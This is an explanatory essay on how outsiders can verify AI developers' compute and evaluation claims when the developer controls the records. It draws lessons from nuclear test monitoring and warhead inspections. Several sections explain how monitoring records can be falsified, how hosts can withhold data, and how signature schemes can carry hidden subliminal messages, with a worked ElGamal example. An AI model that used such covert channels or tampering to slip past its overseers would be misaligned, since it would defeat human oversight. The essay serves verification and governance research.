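# Verifying AI Developers' Claims When the Developer Owns the Monitoring Equipment

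## What has to be checked when the equipment is the developer's own

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), verification means checking whether a developer's claims about its systems are true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists claims about how a company trained a model, which safety tests it ran and with what results, and how much computing power it has and how it uses it. Nearly all the evidence comes from machines that the developer owns or runs. Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because the inspected state often houses, and sometimes builds, the equipment they rely on.

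Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a statement of this kind on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Faisal (2026) noted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that some of the models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier of model capabilities.

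A developer's training compute figure can affect which regulations apply to its models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had treated 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point for regulation when it backed SB 53, California's law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, which would probably bring more of its own models under the rules. So Anthropic had little regulatory reason to understate its compute. But a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would publish the same kind of figure, and readers could not tell an understated figure from an accurate one.

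Such a figure can be calculated in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the operations each can do per second at its peak, and the share of that peak the chips actually reached. For example, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, together do 10¹⁹ operations a second when running at 40% of peak. They reach 10²⁶ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. At 30% of peak they need 154 days. The second method multiplies the model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses on a given piece of text) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by roughly six.

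Outsiders can only make rough guesses at these inputs. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov said he had estimated the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives that figure by the six-operations rule. After the announcement he changed his assumptions to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Both sets of inputs were plausible to a careful observer, so an estimate like this can shift by a factor of four to fit the company's number and cannot serve as a test of it.

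European law also leaves it to the developer to count its own training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its provider must notify the authorities within two weeks. The provider makes the estimate and keeps records of its method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission's guidelines (2025), which include an annex on estimating training compute, allow a count based on the hardware or on the model's design. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider could therefore report 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, within the permitted error, when the true figure is above the threshold.

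To fully check Kaplan's claim, an outsider would need the chip inventory, records of which jobs ran on the chips and for how long, utilization figures, the model designs, and a complete list of training runs. Anthropic holds nearly all of this. Labs usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish conceded that publishing even the headline number had a downside. Anthropic says it wants outsiders to see more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but they would still be relying on data from Anthropic's own systems.

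### Three kinds of record

Activity logs record what people and software did on a system and when, such as which account started a job, what a customer asked a model, or which commands an AI agent ran. Server software writes these logs. The developer's own administrators install that software, decide what it captures, and can usually switch it off.

Compute records show which chips worked on what. A data center's scheduling software produces most of them, with some data from counters on the chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, Dean and Larsen describe a full record as a company database that lists the chip-hours of every workload, with details such as the type of work, the user and the model. One sample entry attributes 96,000 chip-hours of research to a single employee. The company builds and keeps the database, and Dean and Larsen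 argue that their basic method would not be reliable if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they think, the error could come down to about 6%. Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud company that owns them has its own usage records, which provide a second source of evidence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief discusses a scheme in which cloud companies would confirm that a developer had given notice of a large training run before granting it access to the chips.

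An evaluation result is a score or transcript from a test in which a program sends tasks to a model and grades its answers. An outside evaluator may write the tasks and grade the answers, but the model usually runs on computers the developer controls, and the evaluator sees whatever those computers send back. In principle, the answers could come from a different model than the one the developer named.

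### Authentication and certification

The *host* is the party under inspection, which is a state in nuclear verification and an AI developer here. Some papers on AI call it the prover. The *verifier* is the party that checks the host's claims, and can be another state, an international body, a regulator or an outside evaluator.

American arms-control specialists have separate terms for the verifier's checks on the equipment and the host's. In *Authentication Procedures* (2001), a report from a US government working group, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues define *authentication* as the process by which the verifier gains appropriate confidence that a monitoring system accurately reports the true state of what it monitors. *Certification* is the process by which the host assures itself that the equipment will not reveal secrets and is fit to operate in its facility. The International Atomic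 Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, instead used "authentication" for checks on data and "vulnerability assessment" for checks on equipment.

Either task alone is manageable, but together they create a conflict over who handles the device last. A verifier who has taken the instrument apart and found it sound wants nobody from the host to touch it before the measurement. A host that has made sure the instrument contains no hidden transmitter or memory wants nobody from the verifier's side to touch it either. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that both parties want last possession and cannot both have it. Either party can veto the design, though the host requires total confidence that nothing leaks, while the verifier settles for "appropriate" confidence that the reading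 is right.

The same problem applies when the developer buys a standard commercial product. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz counts equipment as host-provided whenever the host was the last to have sole control of it, regardless of who made it. By that standard, nearly every chip in an AI company's data center is host-provided.

MacArthur and colleagues propose choosing the inspection equipment at random. The two sides design the instrument together, the host certifies several identical copies, and the verifier randomly picks one to use for the inspection and another to take home and dismantle. Suppose the host has rigged five of ten copies. The cheating succeeds only if the verifier uses a rigged copy and dismantles a sound one, which happens with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. No other number of rigged copies gives the host better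 odds, and with five the verifier finds a rigged one half the time. The procedure depends on guarding every copy throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that it can be cumbersome and expensive. Servers and chips could be checked in a similar way, but a whole data center could not.

The rights an AI company keeps when it hosts an evaluation already affect what the public learns about it. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made, but readers have to trust METR on much of the rest.

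### Four questions for every case

Kouzes and colleagues divide the question of whether an instrument is genuine into four parts: whether its design is correct, whether the builders followed that design, whether the finished system works as designed, and whether it contains hidden features that would let false information through. They warn that the cost rises steeply with the confidence a verifier wants, and that no amount of spending can provide certainty.

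A record has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since it was made. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, adds that the data must come from the specified device and the agreed period. Even an unaltered reading is useless for verification if it comes from another device or period.

*Completeness* means that the equipment recorded every relevant event and that the host handed over every record. A verifier can judge correctness one device at a time, but Brotz treats completeness as a task for the whole monitoring system, because a flawless meter on one cable provides no information about a second cable.

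A verifier also has to check whether the record means what the host says it means. Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the "released" models, so it could be true even if a few training runs were much larger, or if the company used any amount of computing on models it never released. A reader could misunderstand the claim even if Kaplan is entirely honest. The user backslashN reports a clarification on social media that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards. Nesov still could not tell which number format the operations used, which matters because chips do more operations per second in less precise formats. Test scores can be misunderstood in the same way. Kaplan's essay compares models on an Anthropic index of capability, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out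 that the scores came from differing test configurations.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Cryptography works well for the second question and less well for the others. Suppose a developer's compute records contain the line "run 7: 40,000 chip-hours". A *hash* function turns the line into a short fingerprint, say 9c41 (real ones are much longer). Anyone who runs the same line through the function gets the same fingerprint. Changing 40,000 to 30,000 produces an unrelated one, say e07b. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different line that also produces 9c41.

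The developer can now make a *commitment* by sending the verifier the fingerprint on Monday and keeping the line to itself. In June the verifier asks to see run 7, the developer reveals the line, and the verifier recomputes the hash. If the result matches the fingerprint, the line has not changed since Monday. The developer also adds a long random number to the line before hashing it, and reveals that number in June too. Without it, the verifier could try every plausible number of chip-hours until one produced 9c41.

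A *digital signature* ties a record to a signer. The developer's server uses a secret key to compute a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record. Arms-control engineers use related checks on equipment. Brotz describes comparing the hash of an instrument's software with the hash of a trusted "golden copy", a check that fails if even one bit has been altered.

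None of this makes the line true. If run 7 really used 90,000 chip-hours, the developer can hash and sign the false figure of 40,000 on Monday, and every later check will pass. If run 8 never entered the records, there is no fingerprint to check. Researchers have formally proved that signed logs have this limit.

### What random checks can catch

A verifier rarely has time to examine everything, so it samples. Let a fraction *f* of the items on a list be false. One random draw lands on a true item with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws all do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore about

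1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of catching at least one false item is about 95%. The length of the list hardly matters as long as it is much longer than the sample, which makes sampling attractive for large sites. The chance drops sharply when a smaller fraction is false. If only one item in a thousand is false, 300 checks catch one just 26% of the time, and getting back to 95% takes about 3,000. A developer with one illicit training run among 10,000 honest entries has about a 3% chance of being caught by 300 checks. The verifier can do better by sampling chip-hours instead of entries, since a run that used a fifth of the company's computing would then turn up almost at once.

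The formula assumes that the check detects every false item it examines. If it detects only half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. Failures may also not be independent, so a forgery that passes the check once may pass it 300 times. The host must also be unable to predict the draw or to rewrite the list after seeing it. A commitment helps prevent rewriting, because the host gives the verifier a hash of the whole list before the verifier picks.

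Sampling also assumes a full list to draw from, so it helps verify only the uses of computing power that a host declares. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying that there are no undeclared uses as a separate job. Such uses could be in known data centers, where the verifier can try to match all available chip-hours against declared work, or in hidden data centers.

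If Kaplan's figure is right, undeclared activity is harder to check for. backslashN called the figure bad news for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because capable models seem to need less compute than the designers of those agreements assumed. Baker and colleagues aimed to cover projects using thousands of chips for several months. At the rates in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2,500 chips 116 days, which is near the bottom of that range.

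## Nuclear test monitoring: stations run by the states they watch

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell the two apart. American negotiators therefore wanted a nuclear test ban to let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy. Sealed instruments on Soviet soil looked like a way to reduce the number of visits, provided that the United States could trust equipment housed by its rival.

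### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was asking for 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961 and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three, believing an American negotiator had mentioned a number between two and four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the negotiator had said eight to ten. By March 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

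According to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), published in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. The proposed network of national stations could definitely identify 20 of them and would find some signs of an earthquake in another 75, leaving 75 tremors of unknown origin. If one of those had been a secret explosion and the Americans had picked their visits at random, seven visits would have had a 9% chance of finding it, and three visits 4%. In practice, intelligence and geography would have helped them choose. But William Foster, who led the American side in the January 1963 talks, pointed out that with a quota of three, his government could use only two visits for most of the year, because it would have to save one until nearly the end.

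Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty the two countries signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

### Black boxes

Soviet and American scientists discussed unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes", in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings on arms control. The version that American officials described to Congress was a large underground vault that staff of an international commission would visit from time to time and keep sealed between visits.

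The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* describes how sealed automatic stations, or boxes, could check the data from a host country's own seismic stations. The Soviet delegation handed over a list of 73 seismic stations that the Soviet Union already ran and offered to send their data to an international center. The Americans also had good stations, and suggested putting most of the automatic stations on US soil next to them to validate the data that American staff collected. Each box would record for two or three months until a courier came for the data. A host that falsified its own station's record would then also have to falsify the record in the sealed box.

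As a further check, Kennedy wanted visiting observers to bring portable seismometers and set them on the pedestals inside the vault, to get an independent reading from the same spot. He also objected to the three sites Khrushchev had offered, all outside the most earthquake-prone areas. Stations there would help detect tremors but would do little to show which ones were earthquakes. A host that chooses where the instruments go can therefore limit how useful the data are without falsifying them. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the sites.

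Officials disagreed about how much the boxes would help. Estimates at the congressional hearings put the improvement in identifying events at 15% to 60%. If the higher figure meant that the boxes would settle 60% of the 75 doubtful cases, 30 would remain, and three random visits would have a 10% chance of finding the explosion, slightly better than seven visits without boxes. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament that unmanned stations could not remove the need for inspections (Hansard, 1962). Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, was more dismissive. He wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the boxes would add "relatively little" and complicate the system considerably. The Soviet Union would accept three boxes and the United States wanted seven, and Wiesner advised Kennedy that the president could take the three or drop the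 idea.

### Simmons's problem

A courier can carry a recording out of the country under guard, but a station that reports continuously has to send its data over cables or radio links that the host country controls. The host could replace the recording of an explosion with one from a quiet day. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades on this problem. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons, who published their solution, assumed that the sensors worked and that the host would cheat only by tampering with the data.

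Encrypting the station's data would prevent the host from altering it convincingly, but the host could then no longer check what the station sends. The verifier would seal a secret key inside the station and keep a copy, and the station would encrypt everything it sent. The host would be forwarding unreadable messages from a foreign device on its own territory, and could not rule out that they described troop movements. Simmons took it as a requirement that the host be able to read everything the station sends.

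The station could instead send its reading unencrypted, with a short code computed from the reading and the secret key. The host can read the data, but without the key it cannot produce the right code for altered data. It also cannot read the code, and can check it only with the key. A host that had the key in advance could forge readings, so the verifier must hand over each key only after the message has been sent. Until then, the host must take the verifier's word that the code hides nothing. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, warned that this might be too great a risk with a long message.

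A shared key also can't convince anyone else, because the verifier has the key and could invent a recording of an explosion and attach a valid code. If the verifier took a recording to the United Nations, the host would call it a forgery whether or not it had tested a weapon, and no third country could tell whether the host or the verifier was lying.

Digital signatures avoid this problem. Only the station needs the private key that makes the code, while the host, the verifier and any third country can all hold the public key. In Simmons's version, the station uses the private key to encrypt each reading along with some agreed padding. Before forwarding the message, the host decrypts it with the public key and checks that it contains the expected reading. If each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros, a coded message that the host makes up at random has a one in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance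 of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros. Even if it did, the host could not have chosen the reading.

If the verifier built the station and kept a copy of the private key, it could forge data as easily as before. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons solved this by chaining together two or more authentication devices, each supplied by a different party. A forger would then need every party's help, so each party has to trust only the device it contributed. None of the data is ever secret from anyone.

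### A message inside the signature

By then Simmons had also found that a signature can carry a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), each silo would have contained a sealed unit with a missile sensor and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The Soviets would have queried all 1,000 units and expected no more than 100 to report a missile, while trucks shuffled real and dummy missiles between silos.

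Simmons realized that the Soviet module could use its codes to reveal where the missiles were. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. The US National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but would be easy to prevent, and according to Simmons, the United States dropped the scheme because of its cost. A ScienceBlogs reader doubted that the arms treaty of the time limited Minuteman missiles in this way, and Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile.

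His simplest example hides a single bit. The station secretly has two private keys, and messages made with either one decrypt correctly under the same public key. The host decrypts a message, finds the right reading and sees nothing wrong. The intended receiver, who knows both private keys, works out which one the station used and reads that choice as a 0 or a 1.

Standard signature schemes leave room for much longer messages. In the scheme of the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a prime number *p*, a base *w* and a secret number *u*, and publishes *k* = *w*ᵘ (mod *p*). To sign a reading *m*, the signer chooses a fresh random number *r*, computes *x* = *w*ʳ (mod *p*), and solves

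*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

for *y*. The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check that *w*ᵐ equals *k*ˣ · *x*ʸ (mod *p*).

Let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, so that *k* = 8, and let the reading be 15. With *r* = 3 the signature is (10, 7), and with *r* = 5 it is (20, 1). Both are valid, since both sides of the check come to 19. The host cannot tell that *r* was not random, but a receiver who knows *u* can solve the same equation for *r*. For the signature (10, 7), *m* − *ux* is 15 − 60 = −45, which equals 21 (mod 22), and dividing by 7 gives 3. A station can therefore send a secret 3 by using *r* = 3. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

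The receiver needs the station's private key to do this, so the trick mainly helps whoever made the key. A rigged station can still leak a few bits to a receiver without the key, by trying values of *r* until the last few bits of *x* match the message. Ten bits take about 1,000 tries, which is little work for a computer.

The host state risks having a monitoring station on its territory also used for spying. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed that the host pass all messages along and mix its own random numbers into them. The receiver can still confirm where the data came from, but it no longer sees the station's choice of random numbers, which could carry hidden messages. The method requires repeated rounds of questions and answers between the station and the receiver, and the host must deal separately with cruder signals, such as small changes in the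 timing of messages. Some proposals for monitoring data centers include similar filters.

### The International Monitoring System

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Its International Monitoring System is to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009) lists 170 seismic stations, 11 that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, has certified more than 300 of the 337 facilities.

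Host states own and operate the stations. The CTBTO collects the data and sends it to its members, who decide for themselves whether anyone has broken the treaty. Most of the network is host-provided by Brotz's standard of last sole control.

The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. India, North Korea and Pakistan did not sign, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The stations therefore operate provisionally, and no member can yet demand the on-site inspections the treaty provides for. Even with the treaty in force, an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council.

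### Who holds the keys

*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (Sandia, 1996) recommended public-key signatures for a treaty with many parties. A second Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), recommended them for commands sent to the stations as well and proposed dividing control of the keys among several parties. It also noted that the states had not yet agreed on whom the system should protect against.

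*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how an international organization built such a system from 1999 onward. The paper does not name the organization, but the system's worldwide sensors in the earth, the oceans and the air match the CTBTO's. Each station signs its data as they are recorded and as close to the sensor as possible. When a station is ready to start signing, a team generates the station's pair of keys on site. The observers in the team send the public key to a central office in messages that they sign themselves. Several operators there check the observers' signatures, and the office issues a certificate only if enough operators approve, so no single person can get a false key accepted. The certificate is an electronic document stating that the public key belongs to that station.

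Many member governments preferred the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American standard, to the better-known RSA method. They worried about spreading encryption technology, and in principle a DSA key can only sign. But DSA is a descendant of ElGamal's scheme and has the same free random number in every signature, which leaves Simmons's channel open. Somebody who knew the private key could hide up to 20 bytes in each of this system's 40-byte signatures, or about 170 kilobytes a day at one signature every ten seconds.

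Much of the system's security now depends on people whom the host states choose. For a course in April 2026, the CTBTO invited member states to nominate station operators, who would learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on commercial digitizers (the devices that turn a sensor's signal into numbers). If a host could copy the private key out of the digitizer, it could sign any data it liked. Only the observers and the physical protection of the equipment guard against this.

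The stations also receive commands, for instance to replace their keys. A station checks the signature on each command against a list of authorized people and ignores the command if the check fails. Crawford and Chadwick admit that a station with an outdated list might obey somebody who had lost that authority. They planned to require several people to issue the same command, but the organization had not yet done this. If an intruder made a station generate a new key, the center would notice, because it would have no certificate for that key and the station's data would fail the check. The center would then stop accepting the data until someone had visited and repaired the station.

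### Guarding the vault

A signature protects data only from the moment of signing. In some boreholes and undersea installations, engineers could not put the signing device at the sensor. Someone could then feed a false signal into the cable between the sensor and the device, and the station would sign it.

To guard against tampering, each station detects when somebody opens the equipment and adds a warning to the data it sends. Routine maintenance sets off the same warnings, so staff at the center compare them with a published maintenance schedule. A host could therefore tamper with its own station during maintenance, when its technicians have a good reason to open the vault. How useful a warning is depends on whether anyone else is there to watch the technicians.

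The CTBTO also examines each station before accepting it, a process it calls certification but which is mostly authentication in the terms used here. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (Herrington, Rembold and colleagues) describes how Sandia prepared American stations. Its engineers placed a station's seismometer beside one with known calibration and compared the two recordings. They fed the digitizer a signal timed by GPS to see whether it timestamped the data correctly. They also tested the intrusion alarms, the signatures and the procedure for changing keys remotely.

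Some stations had to run for at least three months before they could qualify. Sandia then held a rehearsal inspection, after which a CTBTO team came, requested its own tests and listed the problems to fix. Herrington and colleagues say the signatures had been difficult to get right, partly because station operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications. The first station they took through the whole process was in Nevada.

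These tests cover most of what Kouzes and colleagues ask about an instrument, but hidden features are harder to rule out. Sandia, an American laboratory, reviewed the software of the signing devices used at American stations, so other countries had to decide how much to trust its review.

### The stations that went silent in 2019

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa missile range on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five people, and radiation levels rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Four stations of the monitoring system, three seismic and one for low-frequency sound, recorded the event. Two days later, two Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data. Two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13.

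The station operators told the CTBTO that they had communication and network problems. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the accident was none of the organization's business and that sending data from the stations was voluntary for every country. He had a point about the law, because the treaty was not in force. But if the network had simply failed, Russia had no need to argue that sending data was voluntary. Some of the stations were sending data again by August 20, and their operators began to supply data for the missing days.

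Arms-control specialists suspected that Russia was holding back readings that would have revealed what had exploded. Later that month, Russia's own weather service reported short-lived isotopes of barium, strontium and lanthanum in Severodvinsk, which suggested that a nuclear reactor was involved. In October an American official told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Such an accident would not have violated the test ban. Russia may still have had military secrets to protect, and nobody outside the country has established why the stations stopped.

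If the host cuts off a station, signatures prevent it from hiding the gap. It cannot invent data for the missing days without the private key, and the center in Vienna would recognize old data if the host sent them again. But signatures don't help the center tell whether the host unplugged the station or a cable broke.

The timing offers a weak clue. If each of four stations failed independently on 2% of days, all four would be down together about one day in six million. But stations that share a communications link do not fail independently, because a single fault could take them all offline.

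Data that arrive late are as trustworthy as live data if the station signed them on time and the host never had access to the signing key. A host with the key would have had several days to edit them. Stations that sample the air also keep a physical filter, which a laboratory can measure again. But barium-139, one of the isotopes found in Severodvinsk, has a half-life of less than an hour and a half, so a delay of days destroys some of the evidence.

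### What stations in other countries add

Coxhead and Jepsen expected that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events that mattered to the treaty. A state that wanted to hide a test would have to tamper with or disable its neighbors' instruments as well as its own. North Korea hosts no stations, but the network detected its tests in 2006 and 2009.

This works best for seismic waves, which travel thousands of kilometers in every direction. Radioactive particles go where the wind takes them and thin out along the way. After Nyonoksa, the seismic and sound recordings showed when and where something had exploded, but not what it was. Norway's radiation authority found a trace of radioactive iodine near the Russian border but could not determine whether it came from the accident. The Russian air samplers, which had stopped sending data, might have provided better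 evidence.

An AI company's data center has few outside monitors comparable to the stations in neighboring countries that can detect a nuclear test. Outsiders can see the building and perhaps measure the electricity it draws, but neither directly shows which model the company is training. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's usage records are the closest equivalent to a foreign station's data.

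## Warhead inspections: measuring equipment supplied by the inspected side

Seismometers abroad can detect a nuclear test, but to tell whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, an inspector has to bring a radiation detector within about a meter of it. American and Russian treaties have avoided such measurements by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers and counting an agreed number of warheads for each, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. A treaty that limited all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual weapons.

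### Why each side distrusts the other's detector

The plutonium and uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons. A detector that sorts the gamma rays by energy produces a spectrum, which depends on the isotopes in the weapon, their mass and their arrangement. Kütt and Glaser (2019) warn in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that a rival could use such measurements to work out parts of the design. According to *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, the United States was tracking such exposure as early as 1967, in a dismantlement exercise called Field Test 34. The organizers recorded how often inspectors judged a weapon's authenticity correctly and how many classified items the exercise exposed.

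Kouzes and Fuller (2001) wrote in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* that the host will therefore probably insist on supplying the detector. The verifier then has to worry about what they call a hidden switch, a secret feature that makes the instrument approve a fake. A radio signal or a particular sequence of events might trigger it. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* that a verifier that cannot establish the instrument's credibility would save money by simply believing what the host says is in the container.

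### The information barrier

An *information barrier* is a combination of equipment and procedures that turns a secret measurement into an agreed answer, such as yes or no. In the design that Kouzes and Fuller describe, a germanium detector measures gamma rays and a set of counters measures neutrons. Computers inside a shielded enclosure analyze the data and compare the results with limits the two governments have agreed on. The inspector sees only a green light if the item passes or a red light if it fails. If someone opens the enclosure while a secret item is present, a watchdog circuit shuts the system down and erases the data. The shielding also blocks incoming signals, which makes it harder for the host to trigger a hidden switch by radio.

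The instrument also has an open mode for unclassified test sources, in which the inspector can see the detailed data. During the inspection itself, the inspector sees only the light, and cannot tell a green light produced by a real measurement from one produced by a circuit that always turns green. MacArthur and colleagues note that a barrier that is good at protecting the host's secrets is just as good at withholding anything that might confirm the host's declaration.

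### Attributes and reference recordings

Inspectors can test whether an item is a warhead by checking its attributes, properties that both sides agree a real warhead should have. A Russian-built system called AVNG checked three: the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kg, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material.

The choice of limits affects how easily a host could cheat. The United States has disclosed that all its weapon cores that contain plutonium have at least 500 grams of it. A 500-gram limit would pass all of these cores, but also a decoy made with 500 grams. With a 2 kg limit, a decoy would need four times as much plutonium, but genuine cores that contain less than 2 kg may be rejected. Attributes also don't identify the type of weapon, so a host that had promised to dismantle its newest warheads could present old ones.

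The alternative is to compare the item with a *reference recording*, a measurement of a warhead of the same type that both sides accept as genuine. Arms-control specialists call this a template. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) points out that the template in a system from Sandia National Laboratories needs only 16 numbers. The system is based on one that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers.

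Kütt and Glaser's own prototype sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands. If the reference recording has *T*ᵢ counts in band *i* and the inspected item has *M*ᵢ, the instrument computes

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

and passes the item if the total is below an agreed limit, such as 100. Suppose the reference has 10,000 counts in one band. An item with 10,100 counts there adds 1 to the total, which is about what chance alone would produce. An item with 11,000 counts adds 100 and fails on that band alone.

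Specialists generally consider checks based on reference recordings harder to cheat than those based on attributes, according to Yan and Glaser. In a blind experiment, a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, though it had no information barrier.

Comparing warheads with a reference warhead works only if the reference is real. If the host supplied a dummy as the reference, every identical dummy would pass even though the instrument was working correctly, and the real warheads could stay in a bunker. The verifier can partly solve this by choosing the reference warhead at random from missiles on active duty, because a state that relies on those missiles is unlikely to load them with dummies. The verifier must then watch the warhead until the instrument has recorded it. Proposals to recognize AI work from reference recordings face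 the same problem.

The recording also has to be stored for years. It contains secret design information, so the host won't let it leave the country, but the verifier needs to know that nobody has replaced it. A system based on attributes stores nothing secret, and inspectors can test it with unclassified material.

### Joint authentication step by step

Whichever method they choose, the two sides have to agree on an instrument. They start by documenting every part of its design, so that neither can include a component the other doesn't understand. The verifier gets the source code, the compiler that turns it into machine code, and the build instructions. It builds its own copy and checks that the software in the instrument is identical. These steps catch design errors and unauthorized changes to the software, but not a chip that behaves differently from its documentation.

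Brotz recommends similar checks throughout development. Inspectors compare the circuit diagram with the written requirements, then the circuit board with the diagram, and so on up to the finished instrument. It is hard to determine whether a circuit board does everything in the diagram and nothing else, and the tools for this often do not exist yet.

Simple parts make all these checks easier. Geelhood and colleagues want designers to disable unused connections, remove unused memory and, if possible, do without an operating system. If the instrument is made of identical modules, inspectors can compare one with another, and they can photograph the circuit boards to check for changes since their last visit. They would probably notice an extra chip or an antenna this way, but not a change inside a chip. Kouzes and Fuller were willing to give up some performance for simplicity, and suggested that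 an older processor might be better than a powerful new one with many unnecessary features.

After the host certifies several copies of the instrument, the verifier randomly picks one to use and at least one other to take home and dismantle. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection "perhaps the most powerful" tool for authentication. The verifier never has to handle the instrument chosen for use alone, so the host can stay confident that it is safe.

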